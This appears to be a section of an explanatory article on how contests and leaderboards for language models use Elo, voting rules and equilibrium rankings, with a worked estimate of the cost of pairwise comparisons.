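### Contests and leaderboards since 2025

Contest organisers have begun to report equilibrium rankings alongside Elo. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes a contest for language-model agents in social situations where participants' interests partly conflict. The organisers ranked the entries by Elo and by several voting methods, including the repeated version of maximal lotteries, and also tested the five finalists against one another. The leading agents were broadly the same under every method, but their order changed.

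Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues based their Werewolf ratings on Liu and colleagues' method. The method suits Werewolf because a model's success depends on which other models it faces.

Ma and colleagues use equilibria to choose a model for each prompt or type of user. Each prompt or user type has its own agent-versus-agent game, and the winners are the models in the equilibrium's support. This avoids the hardest-task objection, because no player picks the tasks. The evaluator can also include each model's running cost, so that an expensive model has to be better by enough to justify its price.

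In *LLMs Judge Themselves*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had six language models rank one another's anonymous answers. Although the paper's full title includes "game-theoretic", they combined the rankings with voting rules rather than an equilibrium. On one set of general reasoning questions, they compared the results with the overall order from human votes on Chatbot Arena. The average correlation per question was 0.37 for the Kemeny-Young rule and between 0.02 and 0.31 for the individual models' rankings.

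The best-known general leaderboards still appear to use averages or a single skill score. *Deviation Ratings* described Chatbot Arena's ratings as Elo in early 2025. In September 2026, Ma and colleagues wrote that existing leaderboards, and newer methods that adjust for context, rely on models such as Bradley-Terry, which don't allow cycles. AgentBench's overall score is an average that weights each task by 1 divided by the models' mean score on it. None of these methods computes an equilibrium.

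Elo has practical advantages for a public leaderboard. It can use whatever matches take place, and the difference between two ratings translates into a predicted win rate. The game used by Liu and colleagues requires comparing every pair of models on every prompt. With 100 models, 500 prompts and eight judgements per comparison, that would take 19.8 million judgements.

Benchmarks that score each answer separately avoid this extra work. The same 100 models would need only 50,000 scores, one for each model on each prompt, and the evaluator could calculate all the pairwise differences from them. A benchmark such as LiveBench could therefore publish deviation ratings next to its averages without collecting new data.
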